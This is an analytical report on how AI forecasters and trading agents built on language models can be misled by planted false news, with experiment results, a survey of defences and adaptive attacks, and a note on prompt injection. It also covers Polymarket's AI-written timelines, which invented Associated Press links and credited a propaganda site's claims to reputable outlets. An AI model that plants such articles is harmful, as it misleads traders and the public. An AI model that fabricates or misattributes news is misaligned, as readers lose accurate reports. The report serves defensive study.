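Kalshi told AFP that its odds should be "a complement to traditional polling", that a probability is not a guarantee, and that other buyers cancel out attempts at manipulation. It had made a similar argument after the fake polls of August 2026.

Odds can add information to polls late in a campaign. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, found that prices mostly did better than late polls at picking the winners of several key races in the November midterms. But traders also read polls and forecasts, so a programme that shows a poll and then a market price may be presenting much of the same evidence twice. Kalshi's chief executive, Mansour, did not sound as if he was offering odds as a complement to polls. The day after the midterms, he wrote that "the power to decide what America sees changed hands", and contrasted ordinary traders with elites who "live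 in a bubble". The forecaster Nate Silver replied, "Give me a break." *Kalshi's Curious Credit Grab* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that forecasters complained that Kalshi was taking credit for a record that largely belonged to others.

Other traders often reverse a manipulated price move, quickly in a busy market and slowly or only partly in a small one. But a broadcaster's audience sees the price at one moment, and CNN receives Kalshi's data through a real-time feed. If a programme had aired during the Greenland contract's brief spike on January 4, it could have reported a 60% chance. Traders brought the price back down, but viewers would already have heard the higher figure.

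## How easily are AI forecasters and trading agents misled by planted news?

An AI forecaster is a large language model (LLM) system that searches for news and estimates the chance of an event. A trading agent reads news and market data and decides what to buy or sell. Researchers have planted false articles in copies of the news that these systems read, and in several tests a single article reversed most of the forecasts that had favored the opposite outcome. How far this applies to systems in real use depends mainly on whether they would find the article and could check it.

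### From a search to a probability

A typical AI forecaster starts with a question, its resolution rules and a date. An LLM writes several search queries, and a search program returns the articles closest to them in meaning. The LLM rates each article's relevance, discards those with low ratings and summarizes the rest. It then reasons from the summaries to a probability estimate several times, and the median estimate is the forecast.

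False text enters through the search. The LLM then rates how relevant each article is to the question, and this step may favour a false article because it was written for that question. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) found that planted articles averaged 5.8 for relevance on a scale of 1 to 6, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones. By the final step, the article appears only as a few bullet points among others.

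A trading agent can be simpler, taking in recent prices, its current holdings and a block of news, and answering with "buy", "sell" or "hold" and a number of shares. Some agents already handle real money. Wang and Saxena (2026) report in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that Robinhood, a US broker, lets customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts.

People can get false text into the news without hacking anyone. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, cite a fake 2021 press release announcing a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency litecoin. A commercial newswire distributed it, and litecoin rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

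### False evidence and hidden instructions

Planted text can also contain instructions addressed to the model, which security researchers call prompt injection. These instructions are meant to make the model abandon its task, whereas false evidence gives the model a report of something that didn't happen to use in that task.

*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested LLM trading agents on company news, and the prompt described headlines as data, not instructions. Such a warning doesn't protect a model against a false headline, because the model is supposed to use the data.

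### One article among 17.4 million

Lu and Zhang tested forecasters on 500 questions that had already resolved, two-thirds of them from Polymarket. The forecasters could search an archive of 17.4 million news articles, but only those collected in the 60 days before the forecast date, so they couldn't look up the answer. A small LLM wrote false articles supporting one answer to each question, and the researchers added these to their own copy of the archive.

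One planted article flipped 56% of the forecasts that began on the opposite side of 50% from the answer it supported. Three articles flipped 70%, five flipped 74% and ten flipped 89%. In a related test, five articles that always opposed the original forecast flipped 69% to 73%. One forecaster's probability that Tether, the company behind a dollar-linked cryptocurrency, would become insolvent in 2025 rose from 15% to 95%. The market price at the time was 9%, and Tether stayed solvent.

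Some forecasts would have flipped without any false articles. LLM answers vary from run to run, and repeating the test with no planted articles flipped 12% of forecasts. Reading extra articles also matters, whatever their content, so Lu and Zhang ran a control with five articles that covered the topic evenly, which flipped 30% of forecasts upwards. Five false articles flipped 74%, so their slant accounts for about 44 percentage points. The comparison for one false article is less exact because the control always used five. If a single neutral article would flip between 12% and 30% of forecasts, the slant of a single false one accounts for 26 to 44 points.

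The neutral articles weren't entirely neutral. The example about Tether reports subpoenas and a shortfall in its reserves, which would worry any reader. The neutral articles may therefore have raised some forecasts on their own, in which case the true effect of the slant is larger than the measured one.

A bigger problem is that these were poor forecasters to begin with. The table gives their average Brier scores, where lower is better. Only 15% of the events happened.

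| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.074 |
| Always 15% | 0.127 |
| Best of the three forecasters, no planted articles | 0.184 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Worst of the three, no planted articles | 0.250 |
| Best of the three, five opposing articles | 0.372 |

Even without planted articles, the best of the three forecasters did worse than a rule that always answered 15%. The worst scored 0.250 (lower is better), no better than always answering 50%, though it had scored 0.159 before it was given any news. All three used small, freely available models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which tended to treat any article about an event as a sign that it would happen. False articles supporting "no" improved the worst forecaster's score to 0.217, since "no" was usually the right answer. Because these forecasters were so credulous about genuine news, we can learn little from them about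 how a good forecaster would respond to false news.

The claimed publisher made no difference, as the same articles moved forecasts by about 21 points whether they were attributed to a major news agency, an obscure site or one of the archive's most common outlets. The forecaster's design may explain this as well as the model does. The model is prompted for each article's relevance and contents but never for its publisher, and the final estimate is based on summaries.

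### Newer models and better searches

Zhang and Stadie ran a similar test in 2026 with much more capable models: GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 5. They also used published descriptions to rebuild the AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, and a system that xAI built around Grok. Both systems rank near the top of ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting ability.

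Better models were still misled by planted news. A false article placed at the top of the model's reading reversed 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that disagreed with it. The rate was 88% for politics, 83% for economic releases and 51% for sport. On questions about share prices, it was 82%.

The false article changed 52% of decisions on the market questions, while a genuine article in the same position changed 17%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an LLM wrote the false article to bear directly on the question, while the search had passed over the genuine one. A true report of equally dramatic news might rightly have changed just as many forecasts.

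In a second test, the researchers added the article to the archive and left each system to find it. The table shows how often each system found it and how often opposing forecasts reversed.

| System | Sport: found / reversed | Politics: found / reversed | Economic releases: found / reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 23% / 16% | 33% / 31% | 28% / 30% |
| AIA Forecaster | 88% / 22% | 98% / 63% | 89% / 46% |
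| Grok system | 85% / 26% | 97% / 74% | 83% / 57% |

The two advanced systems were more exposed because they search more thoroughly. The AIA Forecaster runs ten agents, each with its own queries, and at least one nearly always found the article. Averaging the ten forecasts reduced the article's effect but did not eliminate it. The choice of model mattered more. On share-price questions with the article already in view, the rebuilt AIA system reversed 54% of the forecasts that had opposed the article when it ran on the Gemini, GPT and GLM models, and 96% when it ran on Grok 4.20.

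The models couldn't reliably tell false articles from genuine ones. Asked about one passage at a time, they flagged 98% of the false ones as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. If one article in a hundred were false, they would flag that one and about 45 others. Recent news describes events after the models' training ended, so true and invented reports look equally unfamiliar to them. When told that exactly one of five passages was false, which a real forecaster wouldn't know, the models picked the right one 94% of the time.

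The AIA system comes closest to a test of whether current models can check a source. A supervising LLM reads the ten agents' forecasts and can run up to three more searches. In 29% of runs with the article in view, the supervisor wrote in its reasoning that the event appeared in only one report or was missing from other coverage. But it replaces the agents' average only when it is highly confident. When the system did its own searching, the supervisor replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast towards the false article, which its extra searches had found again.

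The supervisor could check stories only by searching a fixed archive of a few thousand passages, which contained no official websites and no denials of the invented events. Zhang and Stadie didn't test the systems on the live web because they would have had to publish false financial news there. The five models they tested weren't the strongest available by late 2026, and no published experiment seems to have given a frontier model from that time a planted story and free use of the web to check it.

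A firm might not notice from its results that its forecaster had read false articles. On the share-price questions, accuracy was 48% without the false article and 52% with it. But accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way. Overall accuracy barely changed because the forecaster usually followed the article, which was right about half the time.

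### Trading agents and false company news

Wang and Saxena simulated about 10,000 trading decisions on 15 US stocks. In the main comparison, false financial information changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, while instructions to the model changed it 14% of the time. The second figure rises to 16% without the instructions meant to misuse software tools that the agent didn't have.

An attack counted as a success if it changed the agent's action or the number of shares in either direction, even if the agent bought after reading bad news. Changes of action, such as from "hold" to "sell", made up 95% of the successes. A separate test used 22 kinds of false event, each meant to push the agent in a particular direction, and 87% of the changes went the intended way.

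When the researchers repeated 150 decisions with no added text, none changed, so random variation isn't the explanation. Unlike Lu and Zhang, they didn't add harmless text as a control. The instructions partly serve as that control, because they were also extra text and had little effect.

The agent was easy to fool. It was 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, and it couldn't look anything up. Wang and Saxena argue that people who trade on breaking news would choose something similar, since they would miss the opportunity with a slower model. That is plausible for some small investors, but it doesn't show that professional systems are similar.

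Results also varied widely between stocks, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. Stocks the agent had planned to leave alone were generally easier targets than those it had planned to buy. An agent set to trade cautiously changed its decision about half as often as one on the medium setting. But a single false item did little financial damage. On $10,000 accounts, the average effect after two months was $125 or less.

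Signs of authority in the text influenced this agent. In a small test, one false claim that had always misled it stopped doing so once the text no longer attributed the claim to a source. This result may be compatible with Lu and Zhang's finding about publishers, though the two seem to conflict, because Lu and Zhang changed a label attached to the article, while Wang and Saxena changed the article itself. An LLM could easily respond to an attribution in the text and ignore a label that its instructions never mention.

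### Larger models and teams of agents

Using larger models reduced the problem only partly. Wang and Saxena tested five of their most effective false items on five stocks. The items changed 65% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 44% of GPT-4o's and 45% of GPT-5's. Invented market indicators no longer misled GPT-4o, probably because it could compare them with the real ones it was given. It still acted on false company news 93% of the time, since nothing in its data contradicted the story. GPT-5 acted on false company news only 43% of the time, but on invented indicators 60% of the time. With five stocks and three runs each, these differences are rough estimates.

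Labelling the false item also affected the results. In most of the tests, the item carried a label marking it as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. Three other models changed theirs 60% to 72% of the time without the label. The test used 12 items chosen because they had worked well on GPT-4o-mini, so an average item would probably change decisions less often.

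Some developers divide the work among several LLM agents. Wang and Saxena compared three such designs with a single agent on eight stocks:

| Design | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% |
| Three analysts debate, then a trader decides | 74% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to a trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report separately to a fourth agent, who advises a trader | 9% |

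Debate didn't help because the analysts talked each other into agreement. In the most successful design, the trader received a hedged summary that weighed the false story against the other evidence. That design traded about as often as the single agent on an ordinary day, so it wasn't just refusing to trade. But its trading on an ordinary day doesn't show whether it would also have ignored a true report of a scandal. That hasn't been tested, so the 9% may partly reflect a tendency to discount all surprising news.

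Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, found a similar advantage for teams. They fed false negative posts about Apple to agents trading its shares in a simulation of November 2021. When 45% of the posts the agents read were false, the month's return fell by 5.7 percentage points for a single agent, 3.6 points for a team with separate analysts and one coordinator, and 2.2 points for a team with two coordinators. False posts that were randomly positive or negative did no harm on average. The experiment covers one stock in one month, and the agents' model, GPT-4o-mini, may have learned in training what Apple's shares did in 2021.

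### Changed decisions and lost money

Three other studies measured how false news affects an agent's returns. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gave invented stories to agents trading about 100 large US stocks over one month. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fed subtly falsified news to an agent trading bitcoin over 60 days in 2023. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) altered genuine headlines on a single day of a 14-month simulation, in ways that human readers can't see.

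| Study | Return with genuine news | Return with false or altered news |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, flexible agent | 11.6% | 5.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 23.5% | 22.3% |
| Rizvani and colleagues, average of many trials | 19.2% | about 16% |

Returns are a noisy measure of how badly an agent was misled. Liu and colleagues also tried three other ways of producing false news, and the agent earned more with each of them than with genuine news, up to 52.7%. The false news had led it to make trades that happened to be profitable.

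The share of changed decisions is more informative, and in that study it was low. The false news changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.7%), even though the agent was reading mostly fake news every day. By Liu and colleagues' definition, 69% of the news it retrieved was fake. A survey, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), misreports this as 69% of the fake items reaching the agent. The attackers could also adjust the agent's own instructions, which someone who only publishes articles can't do.

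In the *TradeTrap* experiment, an agent that followed a fixed series of steps coped better with false stories than a flexible agent that chose its own tools and actions. The fixed agent earned 5.8%, with much smaller swings. But it had only 27% of its money invested on average, compared with 69% for the flexible agent under the same attack, and an agent that mostly holds cash will look steady whatever it reads. Yan and colleagues attribute the steadiness to the agent's structure rather than to resistance to misinformation.

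In thousands of trials by Rizvani and colleagues, altering one day's headlines made a trading system lose an average of 3 to 4 percentage points. The results ranged from a gain of 4.6 points to the often-quoted loss of 17.7, and an attacker couldn't have known in advance which stock and day would produce the worst loss. One of the two alterations only prevented the system from recognising which company a headline was about, so a failure in the news feed could have done the same damage. The researchers also assumed that the attacker could change genuine headlines before the system read them. That requires a dishonest editor or a break-in, although the 27 practitioners they surveyed broadly supported their assumptions.

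### How well simple defences worked

Lu and Zhang, and Zhang and Stadie, tested defences for forecasters, first against the original attack and then against one adapted to the defence. The table gives the share of opposing forecasts that reversed. The last column gives the share that reversed when forecasters saw no planted article, which is the best result a defence could achieve.

| Defence | Original attack, undefended | Original attack, defended | Adapted attack, defended | No planted article |
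|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only common publishers | 74% | 14% | 77% | 12–13% |
| Forecast from each article separately and take the median | 56% | 18% | 52% | 12–13% |
| Have the model remove suspect passages | 74% | 23% | 32% | 20% |
| Search separate parts of the archive and take the median | 20% | 15% | 38% | 9% |
| Combine the previous two | 20% | 11% | 18% | 9% |

The first two rows come from Lu and Zhang and the others from Zhang and Stadie. In the last two rows, the undefended figure is low because the forecaster had to search for the article and often didn't find it. When Zhang and Stadie gave every run the article, splitting the archive cut reversals from 82% to 14%. Lu and Zhang also tried a filter for machine-written text. It removed every planted article at first, but an adapted attack still flipped 67% of forecasts.

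Every defence worked against the original attack but less well against the adapted one, though some still gave partial protection. The attack adapted to the third defence reversed 32% of forecasts with or without the filter, so the filter still limited an attacker who could otherwise have reversed 74%. The combined defence did best, with 18% of forecasts reversed in its worst result, but that estimate comes from only 42 questions.

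The combined defence has large drawbacks, however. On days without an attack, it changed 29% of the forecaster's decisions, while simply rerunning the forecaster changed 9%. It discarded 39% of the genuine passages and needed 48 LLM calls for each forecast instead of one. Filtering alone removed almost half of the genuine new articles that the researchers tested, which is a serious loss for a system meant to react to news. Only a company that owns an archive can split it, so a forecaster that searches the open web can't use that part of the defence.

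Giving the agent other evidence may make it slightly harder to mislead, without requiring it to discard any news. When Liu and colleagues added a summary of recent bitcoin prices, false news changed 11 of the 60 decisions instead of 16.

### From simulations to systems in use

These experiments measure fairly well what happens after a system reads a false article, but are much less informative about how often a real system would read one. In the politics test, the rebuilt Grok system found the article 97% of the time and reversed 74% of opposing forecasts. If it had found the article only 10% of the time, it would have reversed about 12%, assuming that 5% of forecasts reverse without the article.

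Estimates of how often forecasters retrieve planted articles vary widely. Lu and Zhang's forecasters retrieved them 84% of the time from a very large archive. On Zhang and Stadie's share-price questions, a forecaster that used a similar method to search an archive of about 3,000 passages once found the planted article only 2% of the time. Lu and Zhang's forecasters looked at 20 articles instead of five passages, and many of their questions probably had little genuine coverage to compete with the false article, whereas large companies always get plenty of coverage. If this difference in coverage helps explain the gap, obscure questions are the easiest to attack, and many thinly traded prediction-market contracts are obscure.

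Real systems may also have information that the simulations left out. A false report about a well-known company usually draws a denial, but the archives contained none. Wang and Saxena mixed a false item with up to 240 other headlines and it still worked every time, but those headlines were general market news and none contradicted it. A forecaster that could see the market's 9% for Tether would have had good reason to doubt its own 95%, unless the same article had misled the traders too. Brokers and investment firms can limit the size of a trade or ask a person to approve it, but a trading agent that acts within seconds may have committed its owner's money before a denial appears.

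None of the studies documents a planted article that changed a real company's forecast or trade. This is only mildly reassuring, because evidence of such a case might not be kept. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that studies of manipulated inputs generally don't record which items each decision used and where they came from. Of the trading systems it discusses in this context, only one logs the path from evidence to trade. If commercial systems are similar, an owner who suspected that a false article had caused a bad trade would have no way to confirm it.

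## Does automation make false prices spread further or correct sooner?

Automated traders can remove some pricing errors within seconds, and at least one AI forecaster has improved on market prices. But AI products also repeat odds to people who never visit the markets, and an AI system on Polymarket's pages has invented news to explain them.

### Polymarket's AI-written timelines

On many of its busiest markets, Polymarket displays an AI-written timeline of news events and their effects on the price. The Tow Center, the research group that examined Polymarket's affiliates on X, downloaded the timelines of 152 markets with at least $1 million at stake. CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) reports that the timelines contained over 65,000 entries and 353 links to Associated Press articles that don't exist. One entry falsely listed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as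 a 2028 presidential candidate, and another, six weeks later, attributed a 40% drop in her price to a fundraising shortfall. A timeline also listed Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro as losing re-election in July 2025 and winning it that September, more than a year before the vote.

The 353 links amount to about one for every 185 entries. That is a minimum, because the count covers only one kind of error for one news agency. CJR gives no overall error rate. The errors were concentrated in election markets, so people reading about elections would have seen them more often than the average suggests.

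A timeline entry from May 23, 2026 shows how a true report can become a false one. In a market on when the United States and Iran would reach an agreement, the entry attributed news of a deal to the Financial Times, but there was no deal. The newspaper had written that the two countries were "edging closer" to one, and Trump had put the chances at 50/50. The entry linked instead to Pravda Trump, a site in a pro-Russian influence network, which had misreported the Financial Times story as a finished agreement. The AI summary apparently repeated the site's version and credited it to the Financial Times, which made the claim look more reliable than its source. The Tow Center found over a thousand citations of the same network across Polymarket, dozens of them credited to outlets such as Reuters and The Wall Street Journal.

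CJR doesn't report whether anyone traded on the false entry or whether the contract's price moved. The timelines carry a small warning that they are experimental and play "no role in how this market resolves", and a trader with a lot of money at stake would probably check a report of a peace deal against other sources.

Automated explanations of price movements may do more harm than false headlines. An invented event shown next to the price chart would make a manipulated price movement look like a response to news, which could discourage other traders from betting against it. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

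### Which AI products quote odds?

In July 2026, ChatGPT began showing Kalshi's odds in answers about World Cup matches. DeFi Rate's *OpenAI Begins Showing Kalshi World Cup Odds in ChatGPT Search Results* (2026) found that a search for France against Spain gave France a 59% chance of advancing. The figures differed from Kalshi's live prices by about one percentage point, so they may not have updated in real time. The label "Source: Kalshi" was not a link, so users had to find the market separately to check the price or see how much money was behind it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is showing Kalshi’s World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed whether money changed hands. World Cup matches attract heavy trading, so these odds were probably among the harder ones to distort, and showing odds for an obscure political contract in the same way would carry more risk.

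Google has added odds from Polymarket and Kalshi to Search and Google Finance (Lourdesamy, 2025, *Google Integrates Polymarket and Kalshi Data Into Search and Finance Tools*). Developers can also give AI agents direct access to market data. For example, the data company Bitquery offers a connection that lets Claude and other AI tools look up Polymarket trades.

### How far do AI systems defer to a price?

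LLMs given market prices in their prompts usually make forecasts close to those prices. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found this for most of the models it tested, although they were more cautious than the market about outcomes that traders considered almost certain. In *ForecastBench* (Karger and colleagues, 2024), the best LLM forecaster had access to market prices and scored 0.109 on the questions that had them (lower is better). *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that the prices alone scored 0.096, so the LLM would have done better by copying them. The AIA system scored 0.075 when it could see the prices, which suggests that it added information of its own.

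The wording of the instructions matters too. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) tested LLMs on contracts about which words company executives would say on earnings calls. The forecasts were better calibrated when the instructions presented the market price as a baseline for the model to evaluate.

None of these studies measures how a false price affects an LLM's forecast. When a forecast is close to the market price, the model might have copied the price or reached a similar estimate from the same polls. To tell which, researchers could give a model the same news twice, with a price of 30% in one run and 60% in the other. If the forecast rose by 24 of those 30 points, the model would be passing on 80% of any error in the price. No published study seems to have run this test.

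In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, an informal test before the 2026 midterms, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots to read the polls, the betting markets and Wheeler's own forecasting model. All ten predicted that Democrats would win both chambers of Congress. Without those sources, six predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate. The ten matching answers came largely from a few shared websites, so they were not ten independent opinions. Wheeler removed the polls and the odds together, so the test can't show how much the chatbots relied on the odds.

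### A loop from planted text to quoted price

These products make a feedback loop possible. Someone plants a false article, AI agents read it and buy, and the price rises. Other AI systems then find the article and the higher price, and treat the price as independent confirmation. The people behind the Walter Bloomberg account made the same mistake during the 2025 tariff episode.

| Link in the loop | Evidence | Status |
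|---|---|---|
| Planted text changes an AI agent's decision | Many simulated forecasts and trades | Documented in experiments only |
| The agents' trades move a price | Bots trade heavily, but nobody has counted those that read news | Plausible but unmeasured |
| News and AI products quote the price | CNN, Google Finance and ChatGPT | Documented |
| Another AI system takes the price as separate evidence | LLM forecasts stay close to the prices they see | Conjecture, with some support |
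| Traders act on that system's answer | None found | Conjecture |

Nobody has documented the whole loop in a real market, but arithmetic shows why the fourth link would matter. Suppose an AI forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. It finds a false report and assumes such a report is three times as likely to appear if the event is happening as if it isn't. The odds rise to 3 to 4, or 43%. The forecaster then sees that the market has risen and gives this the same weight as the report, which raises the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%. If traders bought only because they had read the same report, the forecaster should have stayed at 43%.

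The final error depends on how much each price increase leads to further increases. If a planted story raises a price by 10 points, and each point of increase leads other readers to add another 0.3, the total is 10 + 3 + 0.9 and so on, or about 14 points. If each point leads to another 0.7, the total is about 33. Nobody has measured how much each point adds in practice. It is probably little for most contracts, because Ibrahim and Zaki found that news articles quote the odds after only a few percent of large moves, even in prominent markets.

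A small error can matter when a product reports only the favourite instead of the odds. Smart and colleagues point out that headlines often treat a price as a prediction of the winner, so errors near 50% are the most likely to reverse the message. A push from 49% to 51% barely changes the probability, but it could change a chatbot's answer to "Who do the markets expect to win?"

### When many agents make the same mistake

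If ten traders make independent errors, some will guess too high and others too low, and the errors partly cancel out. Agents built on the same model may all be wrong in the same direction. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, express this as an effective number of independent forecasters,

*N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

where *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Ten copies of one small model had a correlation of 0.70, which made them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same formula, a thousand copies would also be worth about 1.4. Errors were less correlated between different models, at 0.40, and ten agents at that level would be worth about 2.2.

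Part of the correlation comes from preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards the answers people prefer. In one family of models, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. But the agents were answering quiz questions designed around common misconceptions, and models may share more errors on those than on the news.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven LLMs 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each trading decision that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The remaining parts were correlated across models, and more strongly among more capable models, whether or not the same company had made them. Averaging even a large number of models would leave about half of a single model's variation.

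The link with capability is tentative. The 21 pairs come from seven models, and each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could affect many of the results. The scenarios also included analysts' opinions and recent price trends. Two good analysts might respond to those in the same sensible way, so the correlation doesn't necessarily measure shared mistakes.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which LLM agents traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The agents could see an accurate estimate of the asset's value. When they also saw harmless, mixed commentary, they kept the price close to that value, and every order pushed it in the right direction. In another version, every agent saw eight comments each round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. As LLM agents replaced the random traders, the average pricing error grew to five to seven times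 the baseline. Only 42% to 68% of the agents' orders pushed the price in the right direction, depending on the model.

This is close to the worst possible case. The commentary was unanimous and constant and told the agents to trade on the lower value, while the market had no informed trader who could ignore it. The result shows that agents who normally correct a price can all push it the wrong way. It gives little evidence of how often a false story would reach so many of them without contradiction.

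Real markets show some evidence of similar behaviour. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which found that separate LLM trading calls shared an optimistic bias, cites a study of share trading after ChatGPT's launch. The study found that orders became more one-sided for companies that were hard to analyse. One would expect this if many investors were relying on the same models, but it could also have other causes, such as human investors reacting in the same way to the same news.

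Wang and Saxena note that Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed Robinhood in letting customers hand their trading to an AI agent. In their simulations, an agent misled by a false item typically committed $16,000, about 80% of its buying power. Two such trades would total $32,000, more than the $21,773 that typically accompanied a five-point price move in Ibrahim and Zaki's Polymarket data. But Wang and Saxena's agents traded shares, and an owner might set a much lower limit for event contracts.

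Using agents from several companies only partly reduces the problem, because agents built on different models may still subscribe to the same news feed. An investment firm whose agents all use one model may believe it has spread its money across 21 methods when it has made what *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) calls "a single hidden bet". The paper recommends mixing different models with programs that don't use a language model.

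### What AI adds to a bot swarm

The bot swarm that Cresci and colleagues found in 2017 relied heavily on retweets, and such repetition makes accounts easier to detect. An LLM can write a different post for each account, answer replies and keep a made-up person's history consistent. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder and colleagues argue that such accounts could coordinate with little human supervision, adapt to people's responses and create a false impression that many independent people agree. They warn about what the technology makes possible but don't measure how much a swarm changes anyone's beliefs.

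Besides text, a swarm needs accounts that platforms don't remove and an audience that sees their posts. AI makes the text realistic and cheap to produce, but it doesn't guarantee the accounts will last or the posts will be seen.

Traders are also hard to fool, because they lose money when they believe a false claim and many can check it. Cresci and colleagues showed that the 2017 swarm promoted shares on a large scale, but not that anyone bought them. But traders don't need to believe a false claim about an event for long to act on it, since someone who thinks a minister resigned an hour ago has a reason to trade immediately.

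A swarm doesn't have to persuade people if its target is a machine. The bots that inflated a song's streams on Spotify changed a chart without convincing anyone that the song was good. The Pravda network also appeared in Polymarket's timelines, which shows that a large supply of dubious articles can reach an AI summary. There is no evidence that the network was trying to influence Polymarket, and a better filter on sources could have excluded it.

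### How much trading do bots do?

Estimates of bot trading depend on how researchers define a bot. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) counted a wallet as a bot if it placed orders in every hour of at least one day, typically less than a minute apart. This test misses programs that pause or trade slowly. From September 2025 to mid-August 2026, 0.5% of wallets met the test, but they made 63% of trades and accounted for 28% of the money traded. Bots were on at least one side of 49% of the money traded in August, up from about a quarter a year earlier.

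In *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, Silverman, Popper and Patino analyzed trading since the start of 2025 for Bloomberg. They used a broader definition of a bot, which covered any wallet that averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made 1,000 trades in total. About 5% of wallets met that definition and accounted for 75% of the volume, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. The definition probably includes some very active human traders. The median user in a Pew Research Center sample made 46 trades in six weeks, so someone three times as active would pass 1,000 trades within a year and count as a bot.

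*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) reports that traders with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume on Kalshi in the month before the 2024 election. That is about 150 trades a day, which suggests automation, though some of these traders may be people whose large orders matched many small ones.

Bots are most active when a contract is about to settle. Bitquery found that they accounted for 55% of the money traded in the last 15 minutes, but only 16% when more than a week remained. Newsrooms often quote political contracts months before they settle, when bots supply much less of the trading that might correct a false price.

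### What automated traders correct

Some errors are easy for a program to find because the prices contradict each other. If "yes" costs 60 cents and "no" costs 38, a program can buy one of each for 98 cents and be guaranteed $1. The purchases raise both prices until the opportunity disappears. Traders have made about $40 million from this practice, called arbitrage, on Polymarket, according to *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025).

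Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, searched for arbitrage opportunities in 173 basketball games. In 75 million snapshots of the order books, they found only seven usable cases of mispricing between the two sides of one contract during play. The median case lasted 3.6 seconds, about as short as their method could measure. They found another 290 cases by comparing related contracts, such as one on a team winning and another on it winning by at least six points. The median for these during play was 16 seconds. Most involved only about 15 shares, so a trader could earn very little from each.

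Arbitrage makes prices consistent, but consistent prices can still be wrong. If a false report raises "yes" from 50 cents to 60 and lowers "no" to 40, the two still add up to $1, so an arbitrage program has nothing to correct. Comparing related contracts can expose some false prices. If someone had pushed the price of the contract on Netanyahu leaving office by March 31 above the price of the one for June 30, a program could have profited from the contradiction, because anyone who leaves by March 31 has also left by June 30. But traders who believed he had died would have raised both prices, leaving no contradiction to exploit.

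Other bots act as market makers. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* that successful Polymarket traders tend to post standing offers, while unsuccessful ones accept other traders' offers. A bot that keeps replacing its offers near the old price can quickly absorb an unexplained purchase, which may explain the nine-second recovery that Kalshi reported. But market makers also protect themselves when news arrives. In the basketball markets, the median gap between the best offers to buy and to sell was 3.9% before a game, 10.3% during play and 75% after it ended.

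Bots don't seem to know more than other traders about what will happen. In research that Silverman and colleagues describe, ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than bots but paid worse prices. Bloomberg counted $131 million in bot profits, but Bitquery found that bots lost about $473,000 before fees in markets that opened and settled within nine days in August 2026. The periods and definitions differ, so both results may be right. Neither suggests that bots are good at recognising a false story.

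Crane and Strumpf provide better evidence that active traders improve prices. On Kalshi in 2024, traders with more than 5,000 trades had the best returns of any group. Among those with more than 100 trades, a trader's bets were unrelated to how the trader's neighbourhood voted. Kalshi's prices that month were also more accurate than poll-based forecasts in the presidential race and in 19 Senate races. The returns were partly luck, though, because the busiest traders put 64% of their presidential bets on Trump, who won. The study also doesn't separate bots from people or measure how quickly either group corrected an error. No study seems to isolate the effect of bots on the speed of correction.

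After a false report, automation can make prices jump and recover faster, but it doesn't make the official denial arrive sooner. In the tariff episode, prices began to rise at 10:09 and the first denial came at 10:33. Faster programs could have bought within a second of the headline and sold within a second of the denial, but the price would still have been wrong for most of the time between them. *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (Hong, 2026) reports that Trump's media company now sells financial firms a fast, machine-readable feed of Truth Social posts, including the president's. A false post from a hijacked account would reach trading programs through such a feed before most people had seen it.

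### Can AI forecasters catch the errors?

An AI system that forecasts well could judge whether a price fits the evidence, which a simple trading program can't do. The AIA system's results suggest that this is possible, because its forecasts were more accurate than the market prices it could see. However, nobody had deliberately distorted those prices. The small models that Lu and Zhang tested were much less accurate than the market, so only strong forecasters could make that judgment.

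Such forecasters could work on thousands of obscure contracts that no professional has time to study. If one estimates a 50% probability and the market price implies 60%, it can bet on "no" and help bring the price down. The potential profit in a thin market is small, but running the forecaster also costs little, so it might be worth using one to correct prices that a person wouldn't bother with.

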